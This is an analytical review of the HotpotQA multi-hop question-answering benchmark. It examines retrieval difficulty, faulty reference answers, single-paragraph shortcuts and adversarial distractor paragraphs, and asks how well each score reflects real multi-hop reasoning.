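A tester can learn more about where the difficulty lies by giving the same model different amounts of help. Yang and colleagues did this with their baseline on the development set:

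| Text given to the model | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 44.4 | 58.3 |
| Two gold paragraphs | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Supporting facts only | 52.0 | 67.0 |

With distractors present, the baseline falls 41.7 points short of a perfect F1. Taking the distractors away recovers 5.3 points, and cutting the paragraphs down to the marked sentences recovers another 3.4. The other 33 points, about four-fifths of the shortfall, have nothing to do with locating the evidence among ten paragraphs. (The absolute scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of HotpotQA, because the development set contains only "hard" questions.)

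*Simple yet Effective Bridge Reasoning for Open-Domain Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that counts against attributing the 33 points to a failure to connect facts. The same baseline design received either both gold paragraphs or only the one containing the answer. Its F1 was 66.1 with both and 64.8 with one, and its EM was slightly higher with one. If connecting two facts had been the main obstacle, removing one of them should have made a large difference.

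Much of the remaining loss comes from the wording of answers. *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (2021) analyzes the errors of a stronger system, which matched the reference answer exactly on 70.8% of the development set. Only about a quarter of its errors, or 7.4% of all questions, were failures of multi-hop reading. In one of these, the system needed the paragraph on the car-hire firm Budget but chose the one on Hertz. Most of the other errors were answers with a few words too many or too few.

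Comparison questions are a better place to look for failures to combine facts, since the question usually names both entities. In the distractor setting, the baseline's F1 was 55.1 on comparison questions and 59.1 on bridge questions, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that comparisons might need better network designs. But its EM was higher on comparison questions, at 48.6 versus 43.4 on bridge questions. A likely reason is that F1 gives partial credit to a bridge answer with a word missing but none to a wrong "yes" or "no". The averages therefore don't show whether combining facts was the harder task.

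A model's written steps can show where it went wrong on a single question. Park, Park and Xia (2026), in *PAIR*, asked the language model Qwen2.5 7B whether the record producer Nellee Hooper or the film director Baz Luhrmann was born first. It correctly wrote that Hooper was born on 15 March 1963 and Luhrmann on 17 September 1962, but it compared the dates wrongly and concluded that Hooper was born first.

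The larger Qwen2.5 32B could not answer without the paragraphs. But when Park and colleagues gave it a partial answer that already contained the two dates, it put almost all its probability on "Baz" as the next word. The larger model therefore failed because it had no way to find the facts, while the smaller one could find them but not combine them.

### Why search fails on bridge questions

In the full-wiki setting, Yang and colleagues' search program first narrowed Wikipedia down to at most 5,000 paragraphs that shared words with the question. It then ranked these by bigram tf-idf and passed the top ten to the baseline. The two types of question fared very differently on the development set:

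| Question type | F1, distractor | F1, full-wiki | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 59.1 | 30.4 | 28.7 |
| Comparison | 55.1 | 50.7 | 4.4 |

Judging by the overall scores, bridge questions make up about 80% of the development set, so they account for nearly all of the drop in the average score from 58.3 to 34.4.

The question about LostAlone and Guster names both bands, so a search can find them directly. But the question about the actress in *Kiss and Tell* doesn't name Shirley Temple, and the government post it asks about has little to do with the film. Xiong and colleagues report that her article never appears among the top results of HotpotQA's own search. A reader would have to learn her name from another article before searching for it.

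The small loss on comparison questions makes the search for them look slightly better than it was, because some have yes/no answers, which a model can guess without reading anything.

How hard it is to find the paragraphs a question needs is also largely separate from how hard they are to read. Yang and colleagues ran their search on 1,000 medium training questions and 1,000 development questions, which HotpotQA labels "hard". The gold paragraphs ranked 288th on average for the medium questions and 304th for the hard ones, so they were only slightly harder to find for the hard questions.

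### Searching in steps

If the second article's name appears only in the first article, a system can search, read and then search again. Qi and colleagues built a system called GoldEn Retriever to do this. In one of their examples, the question is which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg will adapt as a film. The system searches for *Armada*, reads that Ernest Cline wrote it, and then searches for "Ernest Cline".

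Let $q$ be the question and $C_k$ the text that the system has at step $k$, starting with $C_1 = q$. A small network $G_k$ copies a stretch of that text to use as the next search query, and the system adds the top five results to what it already has:

$$q_k = G_k(q, C_k), \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k \bowtie \text{IR}_5(q_k)$$

Here $\text{IR}_5(q_k)$ stands for the five paragraphs that the search engine ranks highest, and $\bowtie$ means joining the texts. After two searches, a separate network reads the ten paragraphs and answers.

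HotpotQA has no example queries to train $G_k$ on, so Qi and colleagues made their own. They looked for words that the current text shared with the next gold paragraph, tried several such phrases in the search engine, and kept the one that retrieved the paragraph best. They call these *oracle queries* because choosing them requires knowing the right paragraph in advance. In the *Armada* example, the novel's title appears in both the question and the first article, and Cline's name appears in both articles.

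A comparison of search methods on the development set used the same answering network and ten paragraphs for each method.

| Search method | Both gold paragraphs found | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's search, one query | 28.2% | 36.3 |
| Elasticsearch, one query | 36.9% | 38.2 |
| Elasticsearch, two steps | 61.0% | 49.8 |
| Elasticsearch, two oracle queries | not reported | 62.3 |

Replacing the search engine raised F1 by only 1.9 points, while adding a second step raised it by 11.6. With oracle queries, F1 was close to the 63.8 that Schuff and colleagues measured for the same network in the distractor setting. The gap between the two settings therefore came mostly from the difficulty of working out what to search for.

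The second query was the weak point. Using an oracle query for only the first search raised F1 to just 52.5. For example, one question asks how many citizens a city has, but identifies the city only by one of its districts, Yau Ma Tei North. After a correct first search, the system searched for the larger district of Yau Tsim Mong instead of Hong Kong.

Xiong and colleagues built a system that reads the first search results, ranks the hyperlinks in them as possible bridge entities, and then looks for the answer in the linked articles. On bridge questions in the development set, this raised the full-wiki F1 from 32.8 to 47.2. The paragraph containing the answer was among the top ten for 76.6% of bridge questions, compared with 48.4% for HotpotQA's search.

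To rank a link, the system uses both the text around it and the content of the article it leads to. Xiong and colleagues write that the surrounding text is more useful, but in their table, removing it lowered the result only from 76.6% to 75.4%, while removing the linked article's content lowered it to 65.7%. Unless the table has the two rows swapped, most of the benefit came from checking linked articles against the question, which takes much less reading of the first article than their explanation implies.

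A system can also write a new question. Malon and Bai (2020), in *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained a network to read the first paragraph and generate a question about the information still missing. For a HotpotQA question about the Nevada city where Randall Cunningham II went to high school, the network produced "where is bishop gorman high school located?" A second network, trained only on single-paragraph questions, correctly answered "Summerlin, Nevada".

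Malon and Bai tested this in the distractor setting on 3,214 bridge questions that had exactly two supporting facts, only one of which contained the answer. Follow-up questions raised the F1 from 21.5 to 25.4. The scores are low partly because many follow-ups were about the wrong thing. For a question about when the Russian Civil War ended, the network generated a follow-up about the war's name.

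Searching in steps leaves a record that a tester can inspect. GoldEn Retriever can copy its queries only from the question or from paragraphs it has retrieved, so a search for "Ernest Cline" shows that it took the name from the first article. The same search by a current language model would be weaker evidence, since the model might have learned who wrote *Armada* from its training data.

### How people score

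Yang and colleagues estimated human performance on 1,000 questions from the development and test sets. At least three new workers answered each question and marked supporting facts. The researchers treated the original worker's answer as the prediction and scored it against whichever new answer gave the highest F1. This produced an answer F1 of 91.4, a joint F1 of 82.6 and a joint EM of 52.3.

These figures measure agreement between people more than skill at answering. The "human" wrote the question while looking at the two gold paragraphs and never had to find them among distractors. The scoring is also more generous for the human because it takes the best of several reference answers, while a model normally has to match a single reference.

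Yang and colleagues also calculated an upper bound by treating each worker's answer in turn as the prediction, comparing it with all the others and keeping the highest score. The answer F1 rose to 98.8 and the joint EM to 84.6. At least two people agreed on the answer to nearly every question. Workers agreed less often on the supporting sentences, which Yang and colleagues think may be because choosing evidence is more subjective. The question writers themselves reached a joint EM of only 52.3, so a score in the fifties is not a sign of weak reasoning.

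### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Vendrow and colleagues checked a random sample of 250 HotpotQA questions. They gave each one to several leading models and read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. They rejected 66 questions (26%) as badly written and found 6 more (2.4%) with wrong reference answers. These are minimum figures, since the check misses a faulty question if all the models agree with its reference answer.

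The dataset's Hugging Face page has slightly newer counts for the same 250 questions, with 67 rejected and 183 kept. The list of accepted answers has changed for 89 of the kept questions, usually because the original left out another correct wording, as with "Salma Hayek".

*CRITIC* (2023), which has a language model revise its answers using outside tools, includes an earlier check, a manual review of 100 HotpotQA cases in which an F1 above 0.6 counted as correct. The reported percentages apparently cover only answers that the automatic score marked wrong, because the categories add up to about 100% without including any answers scored as correct. For a model that only wrote out its reasoning, 20% of these answers were correct but worded differently from the reference, and 9% were correct where the reference was wrong. After revision with tools, the figures were 37% and 10%, and in another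 2% the reference was out of date, so people judged about half of the answers still marked wrong to be right.

Better models make fewer real mistakes, so faulty reference answers account for a larger share of the errors counted against them. In Vendrow and colleagues' sample, faulty questions and reference answers caused 91% of the errors that leading models made in January 2025.

The training data has similar problems. *Rethinking Label Smoothing on Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) gives an example in which a training answer includes the word "times" after a number but the validation answer omits it. A system that copies the training style can therefore lose an exact match. The paper also reports training questions with a second valid but unmarked route to the answer. If the evaluation questions have such routes too, a model that takes one loses points for its evidence even though its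 reasoning is sound.

All this makes it hard to name a single ceiling on scores. If wrong reference answers were the only problem, a perfect reader could score about 98%, based on Vendrow and colleagues' sample, or somewhat less if the sample missed some. But a perfect reader who didn't know how the annotators tended to word their answers would score much lower on EM. When two systems both have an F1 around 90, a small difference between them may only reflect which one has better learned the annotators' wording.

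### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent results differ so much in their questions, prompts and scoring that the same model can look mediocre or nearly perfect.

| Model | Questions and text | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Vendrow and colleagues) | 184 cleaned questions, with background text | no worked examples | 0 errors |
| GPT-4o (Vendrow and colleagues) | same | same, with step-by-step reasoning | 2 or 3 errors, depending on version |
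| Qwen2.5 32B (Park and colleagues) | 40 documents per question | reasoning, then a marked final answer | 74.9 F1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Park and colleagues) | same | same | 59.4 F1 |

Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models or model versions, and all but one made at most four errors on the 184 questions. A model with no errors on that many questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.6%. The scores are also higher than ordinary scoring would give, because the researchers removed ambiguous questions and accepted every correct wording they could find.

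Park and colleagues made the task harder than the standard distractor setting by adding paragraphs until each question had 40, and they scored answers with HotpotQA's ordinary F1. Their models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would perform.

*KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with and without retrieved text on 500 development questions, using some training questions as worked examples. With no text, GPT-4o relied on stored knowledge and guessing, and its F1 was 50.5. It rose to 65.1 when a program retrieved passages by their similarity to the question. KGCaRe also has a language model turn the documents into a network of facts, which it explores in steps, and this raised the F1 to 80.2. With 500 questions, chance can shift an average F1 by up to about four points either way, so the 15-point gain from the network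 is too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4o got about 99% of Vendrow and colleagues' questions right but had an F1 of only 65.1 with ordinary retrieval. Missing evidence probably explains part of the gap but not all of it, because the F1 was also 65.1 when Verma and colleagues put the documents' text directly in the prompt. Scoring must matter too, since F1 penalises every extra word. Another method in their comparison scored 0 on yes/no questions with GPT-4o because the model wrote long answers that never included "yes" or "no".

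None of these results comes from the official full-wiki test. The best full-wiki system that Qi and colleagues listed in 2019 had an F1 of 57.3 on that test, compared with 48.6 for GoldEn Retriever and 34.4 for the 2018 baseline. KGCaRe's 80.2 is well above these scores, but it comes from a sample of the public development questions, and much stronger models have overtaken GPT-4o since its release in 2024.

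Evidence is still harder to find for bridge questions. *PRISM* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to search for evidence. Bridge questions made up 90.4% of the cases where it failed to retrieve all the evidence and 83.8% of those where its answer did not exactly match the reference. About 80% of development questions are bridge questions, so they would make up most of the failures even if they were no harder than comparison questions. If PRISM's evaluation questions had the same mix, a bridge question was about 2.4 times as likely as a comparison question to have missing evidence, but only about 1.3 times as likely to get a mismatched answer.

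## Testing whether one paragraph or sentence is enough

A model that reads each paragraph separately cannot use a fact from one paragraph to find a fact in another. If a question needs two paragraphs, such a model should do little better than guessing. In 2019, two groups of researchers built such models and ran them on HotpotQA, and both groups' models did far better than guessing.

Each of these models scores every piece of text $t_1, \dots, t_n$ using only the question $q$ and that piece, $s_i = f(q, t_i)$, and then chooses the piece with the best score. Because it only compares the pieces' scores, it cannot read in one piece that Buddy Hield was the most valuable player of a tournament and then look for Hield's team in another. But it can still find that one paragraph fits a question about a player's team better than the others do.

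### One sentence at a time

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) makes each piece a single sentence. Its simpler model turns the question and each sentence into lists of numbers, $h_q$ and $h_i$, and computes the score $h_i^\top W h_q$, where $W$ is a grid of numbers set in training. A stronger version uses parts of a reading network called BiDAF to compare the question and the sentence word by word before scoring. Both versions only have to choose a sentence, and the choice is counted as correct if that sentence contains the answer.

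| Dataset | Random sentence | Simple model | BiDAF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |

SQuAD is a useful comparison because few of its questions require several sentences. The model scores lower on HotpotQA partly because each question comes with many more sentences to choose from, not only because some questions need two hops.

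One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The model is supposed to connect the family to The Oberoi Group, then the group to Delhi. But the sentence that places the group in Delhi also shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question. A model can therefore choose that sentence by matching words, without learning how the family and the group are connected. The workers who wrote HotpotQA's questions could see both paragraphs as they wrote, which probably encouraged this kind of overlap.

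The 57.2% figure probably overstates how many questions one sentence can answer, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and a reader may need another sentence to choose between them. Chen and Durrett acknowledge this but think such cases are a minority. They also point out that a full reading network, which could use all the text, did slightly worse than their sentence model, with an F1 of 56.5. That comparison favors the sentence model, which only had to find a sentence containing the answer, while the full network had to give the answer's exact words.

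Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, where the options for each question were the right answer and nine names drawn at random from its paragraphs. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Two models that also read the paragraphs scored 70.0% and 68.8%, so reading the text hardly helped them.

If a question asks for a city and only one option is a city, a model can answer without reading any paragraphs. Random options make this common, and Chen and Durrett note that carefully chosen ones would be harder. The result therefore reflects the options more than it reflects HotpotQA in its usual form. *MuSiQue* (2021), which introduced a later multi-hop dataset, reports that a model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions without any paragraphs or options reached an F1 of only 19.6.

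### Ten paragraphs read separately

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whole paragraphs and required an actual answer. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and ran it on each of a question's ten paragraphs separately. For paragraph $i$, it produces a candidate stretch of text and four scores: $y^i_{\text{span}}$ for that stretch, $y^i_{\text{yes}}$ and $y^i_{\text{no}}$ for those two words, and $y^i_{\text{empty}}$ for the possibility that the paragraph contains no answer. The system then picks the paragraph with the lowest "empty" score,

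$$j = \arg\min_i\; y^i_{\text{empty}}$$

and gives whichever of the three possible answers scored highest in paragraph $j$. In training, the target for the "empty" score was 0 for a paragraph containing the answer and 1 for any other.

This single-paragraph BERT had an F1 of 67.1 on the development set. The best system on HotpotQA's public leaderboard in March 2019 had an F1 of 69.8 on the test set, and several of the systems ranked below it had components designed specifically to combine paragraphs.

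Single-paragraph BERT even compares well with some much newer models. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports a HotpotQA F1 of 65.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 81.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. BERT had the advantage of training on HotpotQA, where it could learn how the annotators word their answers. Even so, a HotpotQA F1 in the sixties doesn't show that a model can connect two paragraphs.

An F1 of 67.1 doesn't mean that one paragraph is enough for 67% of the questions, because some of the points come from partly correct answers and lucky guesses. A better single-paragraph model might also answer questions that this one missed.

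### The bonobo question

One development question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. One gold paragraph describes the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, established in 1991 to protect the habitat of bonobos. The other describes the bonobo and gives its former name, pygmy chimpanzee, which is the reference answer. The intended reasoning goes from the reserve to the bonobo to its former name.

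The eight distractors cover a nature reserve in northern France, a French town known for its fossils, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and five islands or protected areas in the Caribbean. All eight contain the French words "réserve naturelle", which HotpotQA's search program evidently weighted heavily. The distractors mention goats and tortoises in passing, but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. A reader who looks for an animal with a former name can answer from that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

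The same question would need both gold paragraphs if the distractors described other African animals with former names. The reader would then have to find out which animal the reserve protects.

Min and colleagues tested how well this kind of matching works by keeping only five words of each question, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", with no mention of an animal or a reserve. Single-paragraph BERT still scored an F1 of 52.1 on the shortened questions, 15 points less than on the full ones, so most of its score doesn't depend on the details meant to lead from one paragraph to the next.

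The gold paragraphs also stand out from the distractors for reasons unrelated to the question. In an experiment for MuSiQue, a model given the ten paragraphs but not the question picked out HotpotQA's gold paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6, compared with about 20 for picking two at random. This is probably because HotpotQA's designers drew most gold pairs from linked articles, whereas a search program picked the distractors one by one.

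### People with a paragraph missing

Min and colleagues also gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored an F1 of 87.4. Another group saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the answer paragraph, and scored 82.1. In the bonobo example, the second group would have seen the paragraph about bonobos but not the one about the reserve.

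The gap of about five points is small, and chance could account for much of it, since different people answered and there were only 200 questions. The students may also have known some of the answers already. But the result shows that they rarely needed the missing paragraph to answer correctly, even though they were certainly able to use it.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking all ten paragraphs into account.

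| Category | Share | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a professor? | Both gold paragraphs, because the distractors describe other universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? | One paragraph, because only one actress in the ten held such a position |
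| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | One paragraph, because the company had only one founder |
| Single-hop | 8% | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? | One sentence |

They excluded the other 4% because the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous.

The first two categories differ only in the distractors. If no other university had appeared among the ten paragraphs, the Hefferline question would have counted as having weak distractors. Redundant evidence doesn't depend on the distractors, since a reader can ignore the shipbuilding clue whatever the other paragraphs contain.

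The 27% figure is hard to reconcile with the students' results. If they had failed every question that needed the missing paragraph, their F1 should have fallen by about 24 points, but it fell by five. Min and colleagues point out that a model could guess between two or three answers of the right type, and people could do the same. But such guesses would recover only a third to a half of the loss. The students may have known some answers already, or the answer paragraph may have given a useful hint for some questions classed as multi-hop. Both samples are also small, and with 100 questions the true share of multi-hop questions could be between about 19% and 37%.

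### Comparison questions

For comparison questions, Min and colleagues sorted automatically, using rules based on the wording.

| Class | Share | Example | Single-paragraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 45% | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 54.5 |
| Depends on the facts | 36% | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 56.2 |
| Single-hop | 17% | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 70.5 |

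The rules could not classify the remaining 2%. The question about birth dates always needs both dates. The question about magazines needs both paragraphs if the answer is yes, but a reader can answer "no" after finding that either one is not a magazine. The question about which writer was from England needs only one writer's article.

Most comparison questions have only two possible answers, so the scores of 54.5 and 56.2 are close to what guessing would give. Single-paragraph BERT therefore fails where we would expect a single-paragraph model to fail, which makes its success on bridge questions more convincing. The comparison scores also show how much guessing can add to an average score.

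The middle class is probably too large because the rules assign it questions about whether two things are the same, such as whether the companies Cardinal Health and Kansas City Southern are located in the same state. Wherever one company is located, you also need the other's location to answer the question.

### How much the first paragraph adds

A direct way to measure the value of the first hop is to give a model the paragraph containing the answer, then see how much it improves when given the paragraph that leads there as well. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) did this for bridge questions, with no distractors, in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* They put the paragraph containing the answer last. If both paragraphs contained it, the one whose title appeared in the other went last, and they dropped questions this rule could not settle.

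They trained and tested each network separately on the answer paragraph alone and on the ordered pair. They also tried adding *co-matching*, a component that compares the answer paragraph with both the question and the first paragraph.

| Network | Answer paragraph only, F1 | Both paragraphs, F1 | Both, with co-matching, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's baseline design | 70.0 | 70.8 | 74.3 |
| BERT | 77.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 |

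The first paragraph added only about one point without co-matching, but three or four with it. To check that the gain didn't come just from a larger network, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline with co-matching two copies of the answer paragraph. Its F1 was 70.2, almost the same as without co-matching, so the improvement must have come from the first paragraph.

Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that the first paragraph contains something useful for a few questions, which is weaker than their conclusion that multi-hop reasoning is necessary in their setting. The networks could answer most questions without the first paragraph. In some pairs both paragraphs contain the answer, so the first could help just by repeating it.

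Leaving out the distractors also makes the first paragraph less useful. In the Hefferline question, a model needs the first hop to choose between universities, but a model given only the right university's paragraph doesn't have to choose.

### Why HotpotQA's authors counted 92%

Yang and colleagues judged 92% of the development questions to be multi-hop. Min and colleagues sorted questions in two ways, and their results imply a much lower figure. About 80% of the development questions are bridge questions, so roughly 31% of the whole set would clearly need both gold paragraphs, and another 7% might, depending on the facts.

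The two groups disagree partly because they considered different text. Yang and colleagues judged whether a question required facts from both of its gold paragraphs, while Min and colleagues judged whether a reader with ten paragraphs could pick out the answer using only one. Both judgements are reasonable for the question about the actress who played Corliss Archer. Shirley Temple's government post answers the question only if she played the role, so a full justification needs the film paragraph. But a reader who sees only one actress with a government post can answer correctly without that paragraph. The reader would need it if a distractor described another actress who became an ambassador.

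The choice of distractors cannot explain the 26% of bridge questions with redundant evidence. For these questions, the two groups disagree about whether a condition still counts as a hop if a reader can safely ignore it. Yang and colleagues' standard suits someone studying what it takes to justify an answer, but Min and colleagues' is the relevant one for judging a model by its answers, because a model loses no points for leaving a condition unchecked.

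MuSiQue shows more cleanly that a single-paragraph model's score depends on the distractors. It kept the same questions, with 20 paragraphs for each, but changed where the distractors came from. The model's F1 was 41.7 when they came from all of Wikipedia and 32.0 when they came from paragraphs that supported other questions in the collection. Min and colleagues also found that distractors chosen to mislead their model lowered its score.

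More text doesn't necessarily force a model to use two hops, however. In the full-wiki setting, single-paragraph BERT had an F1 of only 38.4, but much of this low score came from search failures rather than a need for two hops. Supplying 500 search results instead of ten raised F1 only to 39.1, while adding the gold paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.1. When the right paragraph was included, the model could often pick it out from hundreds of others and answer without combining paragraphs.

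### From a possible shortcut to an actual one

A correct answer from single-paragraph BERT shows that a question may have a shortcut, but not that another model uses it. A model that reads all ten paragraphs together could give the same answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", either by connecting the reserve with bonobos or by finding the only animal. To find out which facts a particular model relies on, a tester has to change what that model reads.

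The single-paragraph test is more useful for choosing questions. MuSiQue builds multi-hop questions by joining single-hop ones, and uses the test as a filter. It hides the bridge entity in the second question and discards the question if trained models can still answer it reliably. A single-paragraph model had an F1 of 59.2 on a version of the dataset built without this filter and 32.0 on the finished one. The same kind of model scored 64.8 on HotpotQA.

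A tester could set aside the HotpotQA questions that a single-paragraph model answers correctly. A correct answer to one of the remaining questions would be better evidence of chaining, though not proof, since those questions may have shortcuts that the single-paragraph model didn't use.

### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Current language models usually read all their text together, so researchers test them by withholding some of it. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 HotpotQA questions and three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. With all the text, the models answered 81.2% of the questions correctly on average. With the supporting facts deleted from one of the two gold paragraphs, they still answered 69.7% correctly. Deleting a similar amount of background text instead left the score about the same, at 81.5%.

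The fall of 11.5 points is less clear evidence that one paragraph is usually enough than Min and colleagues' study of students, who always had the paragraph with the answer. Tao and colleagues deleted the supporting facts from each gold paragraph in turn, so for a typical bridge question, one of the two deletions removed the sentence containing the answer. A model that needed that sentence should have failed about half the time on such questions. Yet only 16.6% of deletions led to a wrong answer on questions that the models had answered correctly with all the text. The models must often have found the answer elsewhere in the text, guessed it or remembered it from training.

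*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) describes a smaller experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each of 50 HotpotQA training questions, the researchers gave the models different combinations of five paragraphs, two gold and three distractors. The models often gave the right answer with one or both gold paragraphs missing. When the text didn't contain the answer, they often guessed, despite instructions not to.

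One question in that experiment is whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. The gold paragraphs give the years as 1981 and 1996. Without the Beastie Boys paragraph, a model could still work out the answer, because some distractors mention Beastie Boys songs released before 1996. It would then be combining facts from two paragraphs, though not the two that HotpotQA's annotators intended. So a model that answers correctly without one of the gold paragraphs may still have used more than one hop.

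Yun and colleagues give a clearer example of a shortcut. They asked a language model to name the county containing Mark Dismore's birthplace, and gave it a paragraph describing Greenfield, Indiana, as the seat of Hancock County. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable, so it had apparently just named the only county in the paragraph.

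Stored knowledge makes other cases harder to interpret. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested large models such as GPT-4o on 500 HotpotQA questions, with five retrieved passages for each. Even when an automatic rater judged the passages insufficient, the larger models answered at least 35% of the questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses between two options, and in other cases the model already knew the answer.

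Other correct answers combined reading with memory. One question in the study asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model had to supply the role from memory. A model that reads the actress's name in the text and recalls her role has chained two facts, even though the text contained only one.

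## Adding paragraphs that mislead

A tester who suspects that a model skips the first hop can add a paragraph containing a second answer that is plausible only if the model skips that hop. For the bonobo question, the paragraph could give another animal's former name, since "pygmy chimpanzee" would still be the only right answer.

### Building a false paragraph

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote a program that builds misleading paragraphs. They first read 50 bridge questions from the development set and found that 26 had a shortcut, meaning that a reader could find the answer by matching words in the question with a sentence in the text. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 65%.

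One of their examples asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One gold paragraph says that Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and the other says that the company has its headquarters in Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can answer "Mumbai" without knowing where Warrier worked.

The program, AddDoc, makes an altered copy of the paragraph that contains the answer:

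1. It replaces the answer with a word that people use in similar contexts, here "Delhi". If it finds no suitable word, it borrows an answer from another HotpotQA question.
2. It replaces the bridge entity with the title of an unrelated article, here "Valencia Street Circuit". If the copy still named Tata Consultancy Services, it would contradict the original paragraph, and the text would support "Delhi" as well as "Mumbai".
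3. It adds a real paragraph that mentions the new title. Tata Consultancy Services appears in Warrier's paragraph as well as its own, whereas the false title would otherwise appear only once. A model could then learn to reject any paragraph whose title occurs nowhere else.

The finished copy describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an Indian information technology company with its headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra". The question asks for the $z$ in

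$$\text{worked for}(\text{Warrier},\, y) \wedge \text{headquarters}(y, z)$$

Tata Consultancy Services and Mumbai satisfy both conditions. Valencia Street Circuit and Delhi satisfy only the second, so the false chain fails at the first hop.

Each new paragraph replaces an ordinary distractor, so the total stays at ten. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions and found none for which the false answer had become correct. They left comparison questions unchanged because those rarely have this kind of shortcut.

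### How far the scores fell

The main test used four false paragraphs for every gold paragraph that contained the answer. Jiang and Bansal report exact match (EM) because the false answers often share words with the true ones. In one of their examples, "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender", and a model that gave the false answer would still earn an F1 of 0.67.

| Network | EM, ordinary distractors | EM, false paragraphs | EM, false paragraphs, after training on them |
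|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Baseline that also marks supporting facts | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop design | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop design that also marks supporting facts | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The baseline lost 15.7 points. About a fifth of the questions were comparison questions, which had not changed, so the loss on bridge questions must have been about 20 points. When a right answer turned wrong, the new answer overlapped with a false paragraph 96.3% of the time. Some of that overlap was accidental, because the network predicted the first and last words of its answer separately and sometimes returned a span of text several paragraphs long.

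Training the baseline to mark supporting facts cut its drop in score to 9.1 points. According to Jiang and Bansal, this training pushes a network to find the evidence for the first hop as well as the answer. But the same training made the two-hop design slightly worse when false paragraphs were added, so their explanation can't fully account for the results.

The two-hop design focuses on different words of the question at each of two steps and learns to identify the bridge entity at the first. It beat the baseline by 8.0 points on false paragraphs, but it was already 5.4 points ahead on ordinary ones, so most of its lead did not come from resisting misleading text. Training on false paragraphs reduced the lead, and what remained depended on learning to find the bridge entity. Without that part of the training, the two-hop design scored 37.4, slightly below the baseline.

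The method does not work for some questions. One asks who produced the first film Jennifer Kent directed. The paragraph on *The Babadook* contains both the producers' names and the fact that it was her first, which is enough to answer the question. A false paragraph could make a second paragraph necessary only by contradicting this one.

### Learning to chain or learning a new shortcut

After training on false paragraphs, the baseline recovered about 70% of the performance it had lost. Min and colleagues got a similar recovery from a network that cannot chain facts, so the recovery doesn't show that the baseline had learned to chain them.

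Min and colleagues used real paragraphs instead of altered copies. For each question, they took the 50 Wikipedia opening paragraphs that best matched its wording and gave them to single-paragraph BERT, which reads each paragraph separately. They used the eight it rated most likely to contain an answer as the new distractors. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. In a stricter version, they kept only paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as a person. They then retrained the model on misleading distractors chosen in the same way.

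| Distractors in the test | F1, ordinary training | F1, trained on misleading distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Misleading | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Misleading and of the matching type | 40.7 | 58.4 |

Retraining recovered about two-thirds of the 20 points lost to the misleading distractors. The network still read one paragraph at a time, so it must have got better at judging each paragraph separately. Its score on ordinary distractors fell 8 points, which suggests that some of what it learned applied only to the misleading ones.

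Jiang and Bansal's networks could read all ten paragraphs together, so they may have learned to chain. But the false paragraphs contain details that don't fit together, which a network could use instead of chaining. For example, Delhi is not in Maharashtra, and the Valencia Street Circuit is a racetrack in Spain. A network that had seen thousands of such paragraphs in training might learn to avoid them.

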